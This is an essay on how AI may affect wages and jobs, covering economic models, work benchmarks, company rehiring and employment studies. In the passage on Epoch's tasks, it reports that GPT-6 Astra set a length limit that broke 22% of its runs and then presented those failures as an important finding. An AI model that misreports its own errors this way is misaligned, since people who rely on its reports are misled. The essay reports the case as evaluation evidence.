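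Her pay can also be below this ceiling. While AI does only analysis, her wage can be anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of the price of an hour of computing, depending on how much people want care. Once computing is plentiful enough for AI to provide some care, her wage is exactly four fifths of that price. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects AI to start doing every kind of work that is essential for growth. In the town, if AI did only analysis, the amount of analysis would keep growing, but there would never be more than 400 units of care.

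A wage of $4 isn't necessarily a disaster for the carer. When the price of computing falls from $50 to $5 an hour, AI care falls from $10 to $1 a unit, so $4 buys as much care as $40 did before. The carer loses buying power only for things that cheap computing doesn't make cheaper, which may include rent and food.

Even the carer's job isn't fully protected. An American employer can't legally pay most workers less than $7.25 an hour, so a $4 job wouldn't exist. Under the employer's cost rule, the most an employer would pay a worker also falls by the cost of any mistakes she makes beyond the AI's. If the carer's extra mistakes cost $5 an hour and the computing costs only $4, the employer would be better off using the AI even if she worked for free.

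### The optimists and the pessimists

The economics blogger Noah Smith made the optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He imagines a unit of computing that could provide $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor provides only $200 worth of care in the same appointment, but she should still see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 worth of engineering. If the engineering were worth only $500, the AI would see the patient.

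Readers told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that a society with more AI would be richer and would find more valuable uses for it, so diverting AI to ordinary jobs would mean giving up more and more value. In a 2026 repost, Smith stressed that he thinks good jobs are possible, not certain. They depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips or legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use.

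Restrepo assumes that computing grows without limit. In his model, each extra unit of computing eventually adds a fixed amount to output, so the price of computing levels off instead of rising as Smith expects. Wages also level off while the economy keeps growing, so workers' share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The argument holds only if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if production also needs land, the zone would have to compete with AI for it. Wages and rents together would still rise, but that wouldn't help a worker who owns no land.

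Matthew Barnett makes this the basis of the pessimistic case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He treats AI systems as additional workers. If L is the number of workers, K the amount of capital (machines and buildings) and A the level of technology, then

output = A × L^a × K^b

and the wage is the extra output from one more worker, a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. When production also needs a fixed amount of land, a and b add up to less than 1. With invented values of 0.6 and 0.3, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital halves the wage, unless technology improves enough to double output. If the number of workers grows a thousandfold and capital doesn't grow at all, the wage falls by 94%.

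Barnett thinks better technology may outweigh this effect for many years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what a person needs to survive, since starvation reduced the number of workers. With AI, the limit would be the cost of running it, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

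The main disagreement is therefore about what limits computing:

| | What limits computing | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Things that only AI needs, or the law | They can rise as society gets richer |
| Restrepo | Nothing in the long run | They level off while the economy grows |
| Barnett | Land and energy, which people also need | They eventually fall below subsistence |

Smith offers some evidence for his assumption. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chip production harder. But this evidence is about the past, and he accepts that AI could bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food. He compares this to cars displacing horses from cities because they made better use of the land and labour that stables needed.

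Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, argue that most people would become much better off because they have income from sources other than wages, such as investments. But someone with no investments couldn't count on this unless governments shared out the gains, for example through the universal income that Restrepo mentions.

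### Jobs with one weak step

Before AI does everything better, there may be a long period in which it does most steps of a job and people do the rest. Those remaining steps could become very valuable. The economist Michael Kremer explained why in 1993 with a model named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's quality is the quality of all its steps multiplied together, so one bad step ruins the whole product.

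Suppose a job has ten steps, a worker gets each one right 95% of the time, and the result is worth $1,000 if every step is right. Improving one step to 99% raises the expected value by $25. If AI takes over the other nine steps and gets each right 99.9% of the time, the same improvement in the remaining step adds $40. The worker's skill matters more because mistakes in the other steps are less likely to ruin her work.

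Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others. They call this the focus mechanism. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the mathematics. A worker divides her time equally among n tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it. If AI takes over k tasks, total output rises as long as

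AI's quality / worker's original quality > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

For a job with ten tasks, this gives:

| Tasks AI takes over | Worker's time for each remaining task | Quality AI needs, compared with the worker's original quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times as much | 39% |
| 5 | Twice as much | 50% |
| 9 | 10 times as much | 77% |
| 10 | None left | 100% |

An AI that is much worse than the worker can therefore raise her output, as long as she keeps part of the job. The percentages are probably too low for most real jobs, because they assume that a lawyer who has ten times as long to prepare for a negotiation will negotiate ten times as well. If extra time didn't help at all, the AI would have to be as good as the worker on every task it took over.

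Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. Workers' pay can rise when AI takes over part of their job, but how many workers employers need depends on how much customers buy. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day, then become able to make ten each. Nine lose their jobs if customers still want only ten calculators, but the company hires more workers if lower prices lead customers to buy more than 100.

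In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. For lawyers, that could happen if clients want much more legal work when it becomes cheaper and better. Otherwise, a firm may need fewer lawyers.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to economic growth. They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a huge amount of software can't make up for a shortage of electricians. If AI did tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, in unlimited quantities and at no cost, output would be multiplied by

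(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. Unlimited free AI for a third of the economy, roughly half of all the work people do, would raise it by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. But it would more than triple output if σ were 0.75, so the result depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

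Workers' long-run prospects depend on whether AI can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, AI can raise output about 3.6 times with σ at 0.3, but growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Almost all income eventually goes to workers, because their work is the only thing still scarce. If AI can do the last 5% too, almost all income goes to the owners of machines. When Jones and Tonetti simulated a future in which automation continues much as it has since 1950, the growth paths for the two cases were indistinguishable for 75 years. We could therefore see decades of steady growth and stable incomes and still know little about which future we were heading for.

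Their figures are preliminary. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. In a second simulation, where machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, the paths diverge before 2060.

Other researchers have proposed bottlenecks that might last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that physical work, which is often easy for people and hard for machines, could preserve a share of income for workers even with unlimited computing. This requires robots to remain limited in a way that more computing can't fix. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check AI's work and take responsibility for it. That is plausible while people can find errors that AI misses, but if AI does every task better, it also checks work better.

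In the nearer term, workers may move to jobs that AI affects less. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. In that scenario, pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, and pay in other occupations grows faster than it would without AI.

### When AI can do the last step

A worker who does the only step AI can't do may earn far more than the ceiling set by the cost of computing, because no amount of computing can replace her. In Restrepo's model, she loses this advantage as soon as AI can do the step. If an engineer earns $300 for the one approval that a project needs from a person, and AI becomes able to give it for $5 of computing, her pay falls to $5, and there is no other step that only a person can do. Her pay falls gradually only if computing is too scarce for AI to take over the step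 as soon as it becomes capable of it.

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) also finds that wages collapse when AI can do everything. Wages can start falling earlier if automation spreads faster than the economy accumulates capital. Smith, who recommends the model, describes human labour in it as highly complementary to machines until the very end, when it suddenly becomes a poor substitute for them.

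Employers' incentives could make the change more sudden. Imas points out that a company spending $10 million to automate one of a worker's 20 tasks still needs her for the other 19. If she has only one task left, automating it for the same $10 million saves the company her whole wage. He therefore worries more about America's roughly 3 million truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do many different tasks.

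Average pay could be misleading during this change. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that workers' total income can collapse even while the remaining jobs pay well. If 100 people earn $50,000 each and automation leaves five jobs paying $200,000 each, average pay quadruples but total pay falls from $5 million to $1 million.

### Work that people want from people

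The ceiling set by computing doesn't apply if customers want a human regardless of quality. Computers have played chess better than the world champion for decades, yet audiences still follow human players. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing "relational sector", in which part of the value of a good or service comes from the person providing it. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this value would last because humans are naturally scarce.

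Restrepo doubts that the human touch protects many jobs. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. It is much less convincing for friendship, or for sports such as sprinting, where spectators want to see how fast a person can run.

Workers could earn a lot in total from such work if society became rich enough. Suppose total income is $100 today and workers receive $60 of it. If AI raises total income to $1,000 and people spend 5% of it on work done by humans, workers receive $50. If they spend 10%, workers receive $100. Pay would reach these levels only if the owners of AI, who would have most of the money, wanted to buy a lot of other people's time.

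There is little evidence on how much they would want. Imas compares the change to 40% of American workers moving from farms to factories and offices. That shows workers can move on a huge scale, but they moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. *On comparative advantage and AGI* instead compares workers to horses, which people still keep for pleasure, but in far smaller numbers than before cars.

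Existing jobs give only a rough idea of how much work might be left for people. About 5 million Americans, roughly 3% of workers, are home health aides, personal care aides or childcare workers. Many families would presumably still want a person to look after a small child, but these workers have jobs today partly because no machine can do the work. Similarly, the customers in the Gartner survey who wanted a way to reach a person may have cared more about getting their problem solved than about talking to a person.

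### Roles that the law reserves for people

The law can also keep people in work that AI does better. Barnett counts regulation among the things that might hold wages up. About a fifth of employed Americans have an occupational licence, so the law could protect many jobs. But a licence usually restricts who may take responsibility for the work, so AI can still do most of it. If a licensed professional used to spend an hour on each case and now spends five minutes reviewing and signing the AI's work, one person can handle twelve times as many cases. Unless demand grows, eleven in twelve of these jobs could disappear without any change in the law.

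A rule that sets a minimum number of workers protects more jobs than one that only requires a person's signature. American airliners, for example, must have at least two pilots, however good the autopilot is. Such a rule also keeps wages above the price of computing, because airlines can't replace the required pilots with computers. Passengers pay for this through their fares, and they may become less willing to do so if AI makes fewer mistakes than the pilots.

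## What has happened where imperfect AI has taken over work?

Laws like the two-pilot rule protect few workers, so most keep a task only as long as someone prefers to pay a person to do it. Since 2025, researchers have given AI whole jobs that clients or employers had already paid people to do, to test how often it could do them well enough.

### 240 freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of 240 projects that freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, had completed for pay, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human reviewers compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether the AI's work meets the client's brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client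 would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. (Early reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1%, because reviewers had judged only 218 projects by then.)

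Part of the rise may have come from changes other than better models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer models also ran in better software, and a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit per project also rose from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5.

At this success rate, it still wouldn't pay to try AI first on most of these projects. Suppose a client spends $150 on an AI attempt and hires a freelancer if it fails. The attempt saves the freelancer's fee 15.8% of the time, so the client breaks even only if the fee is about $950. If the attempt costs $50, the break-even fee is about $320, still well above the median price. Neither figure includes the time the client spends checking the AI's work. Trying AI first makes more financial sense for the kinds of project it handles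 well, which in the early results were mainly audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

Checking an AI's work is hard to hand over to another AI. The researchers built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human reviewers on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to notice this, and today's agents are weak at using such software. The automated judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing them than for deciding whether to accept their work.

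Unlike METR's software tasks, these projects weren't harder for AI when they took people longer. AI still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but it takes only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. So a freelancer can't assume that long projects are safe from automation.

The test leaves out physical work, projects that need long-term evaluation and anything that requires talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service. It could overstate how much freelance work AI can do, because AI can't do most physical work, or understate it, because companies already use AI widely for customer service. The test also compares AI's work with a professional's finished work that had already passed a quality review. A second freelancer given the same brief might fall short on some projects too, so the human baseline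 shouldn't be 100%.

### Why can one model score 85% and 6%?

GPT-5.5 passed only 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that it matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval, the company's own test of office work.

According to Epoch AI, GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations. An expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by an AI, and ranks them. AI models have improved quickly, and the best one in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals 47.6% of the time on a set of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

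Most of the difference between the two tests probably comes from the work they include. GDPval consists of clearly specified tasks, such as producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Many freelance projects require 3D models, video or several files that must be consistent. An AI that writes a good report may still be unable to design a ring that a jeweller could make. But even in an office, somebody has to work out what the task is before specifying it. GDPval leaves out that step, and its win rate doesn't show how serious the AI's mistakes are on the tasks it loses.

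Developers have been moving to harder tests as scores rise. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on an internal second version of GDPval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 40.9% on the company's own data science tasks and 50% on its design tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores only 12% on a benchmark of specialised work such as chip design, law and finance. The benchmark's makers chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how much ordinary work AI can do.

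### Eleven tasks at Epoch

Epoch AI, a research organization, tried to automate its staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 of its everyday tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee gets, and attempted each task once, without help.

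The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. An AI with an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements will meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time. The requirements it misses may also be the hardest.

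The most worrying mistake came in a pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed this claim. Fable 5.1 made a more obvious mistake when it crammed too much into a chart, despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

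Epoch's standard is strict in two ways. The models had only one attempt, whereas employees normally get comments on a draft and improve it. The score also leaves out a basic chart-making task that Epoch now partly automates in its own work. Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably the first time.

In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). These results are good evidence that AI can't yet replace a researcher at Epoch, but weaker evidence about employers who need only adequate work or who can divide a job between AI and staff.

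### Companies that brought people back

Some companies replaced people with AI and then changed their minds. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

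Klarna reversed its plan to rely on AI alone, but AI still does much of its customer service work. By November 2025, it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Its own workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. Many of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so the workforce figures don't include them.

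Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer mistake. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged whether it needed the roles, and let the workers stay. By the union's account, the bank had misjudged its workload, which is a different problem from an AI giving customers wrong answers.

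Ford's hiring of about 350 experienced engineers is weaker evidence that AI failed, because a carmaker can need such engineers for many reasons, such as quality problems that began long before it used AI. Their return is evidence of AI's failure only to the extent that AI had taken over their work.

Such regrets seem common in surveys, but the percentages are easy to misread. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior managers in 2025. It found that 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those managers thought they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. That is about 21% of all the managers surveyed. The managers with regrets didn't necessarily rehire anyone, since they may have thought they had dismissed the wrong people or paid too much to do it. Surveys about rehiring by Robert Half, a recruitment company that earns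 money when companies hire, need the same care. The percentage of managers who rehired after cutting jobs because of AI isn't the percentage of all employers who did so, or of the lost jobs that were refilled.

### Work that moved to AI despite its errors

Other companies have kept using AI for customer service. In September 2025, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said that the software company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling much of the work.

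Translation has moved to AI over a longer period. Machine translation was useful to people who only wanted the gist of a text long before it was good enough to publish. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, so the share among all translators could be lower.

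Freelance marketplaces give a more direct measure of demand, because a client who switches to AI stops posting jobs. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Vollna, a data company, counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects. In 2025, postings fell by 32% for writing, 27% for information technology and 20% for translation. Upwork told investors that AI was reducing its contracts of $500 or less. Work for beginners has shrunk faster, with entry-level projects falling by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects.

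Some of this fall may not be due to AI, since clients can also leave Upwork for other marketplaces or cut spending in a weak economy. A study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). This is much smaller than the fall in postings, though the two figures cover different periods and categories.

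Much of the work of programming can move to AI while people remain responsible for it. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Engineers still decide what to build and review the results, so this figure doesn't measure Claude's share of their work as a whole. Automatic tests also catch many of Claude's mistakes.

OpenAI reports that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved starting a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Its researchers still used them heavily. The median researcher's use that month would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The median researcher also said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months.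 The researchers work for a company that sells the agents, and they pay nothing to use them, but they clearly find them valuable despite the failures.

### Have people lost their jobs?

So far, there is strong evidence that tasks have moved to AI and moderate evidence that employers hire fewer young people for some jobs as a result. There is little evidence that AI has reduced overall employment.

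The best-known study of young workers and AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% (16% in a revised version) compared with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment in July 2025 was nearly 20% below its peak in late 2022.

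Brynjolfsson and his colleagues couldn't randomly assign AI to employers, so something else might explain the result. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The researchers therefore compared workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same company, since a company's general troubles would affect both groups. They also got similar results when they left out technology companies. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. These results make AI a plausible cause, but a company might still cut junior staff in exposed jobs for another reason, such as moving the work abroad.

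*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but the estimates ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1%.

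These two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Danish data end in 2024, when most people used chatbots and few used agents. An average over workers of all ages can also hide a change among the youngest. If 5% of an occupation's workers are aged 22 to 25 and their employment falls by 16%, total employment in the occupation falls by only 0.8%.

Unemployment figures can miss this change too. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They did find that young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations than in 2022, although the result was barely statistically significant. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

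Jobs that are never created are even harder to see. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the US with different levels of Google Translate use. For each additional percentage point of growth in its use, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that without machine translation, there would have been about 28,000 more translators' jobs by 2023. Translators were losing potential work to a system that made plenty of mistakes long before language models arrived.

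### What has happened to pay?

Pay seems to have changed faster for freelancers than for employees. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork soon after the release of ChatGPT. In the occupations ChatGPT affected most, such as writing, freelancers got about 2% fewer contracts each month and earned about 5% less. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employers had adjusted by employing fewer young people, while salaries barely changed.

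AI may also weaken the reward for skill. Siddiq and Zhang found that in the most exposed categories, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. One explanation is that clients with AI may need less expertise from the people they hire. Another is that AI has made profiles uninformative, as it did freelancers' written applications in Galdin and Silbert's study.

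There is more work for people who use AI, but it doesn't always pay better. On Upwork, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average pay per contract fell by 13%, so total spending on these contracts rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both findings could be true if they cover different kinds of work. Both also depend on Upwork's own data.

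At Klarna, average pay rose by about 60% between 2022 and late 2025, but the workforce nearly halved, so total pay fell by about 15%.

### Why are radiologists still in demand?

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better than them within five years. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists didn't lose their jobs. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in Works in Progress that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The average radiologist earned about $520,000, roughly 48% more than in 2015.

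One reason is that radiologists do much more than read images. Mousa cites a study in which reading took up only 36% of their time. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, talking to patients and teaching. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%. If it cut radiologists' reading time by the same percentage, it would save about 16% of their total working time. If the amount of work grew by 5% a year, that growth would cancel out the saving in about three and a half years.

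Demand for scans has been growing, partly because populations are ageing. Faster reading can increase it further, because doctors order more scans when they get the results quickly. Translation has become cheaper, and people now translate far more text than before, but machines do most of the additional work.

Radiologists have also kept their work because of limits on what AI can do and who may use it. Most AI products for radiology look for particular problems, such as a stroke or a lung nodule, so a hospital would need many of them to cover everything a radiologist might notice. They often do worse at hospitals whose equipment or patients differ from those in their training data. Regulators have approved most of these products only as aids to a doctor, and insurers may refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. A hospital that buys an AI system therefore usually still has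 to pay a radiologist to read the scan, whereas a client who needs a contract translated can accept the machine's version without paying a translator.
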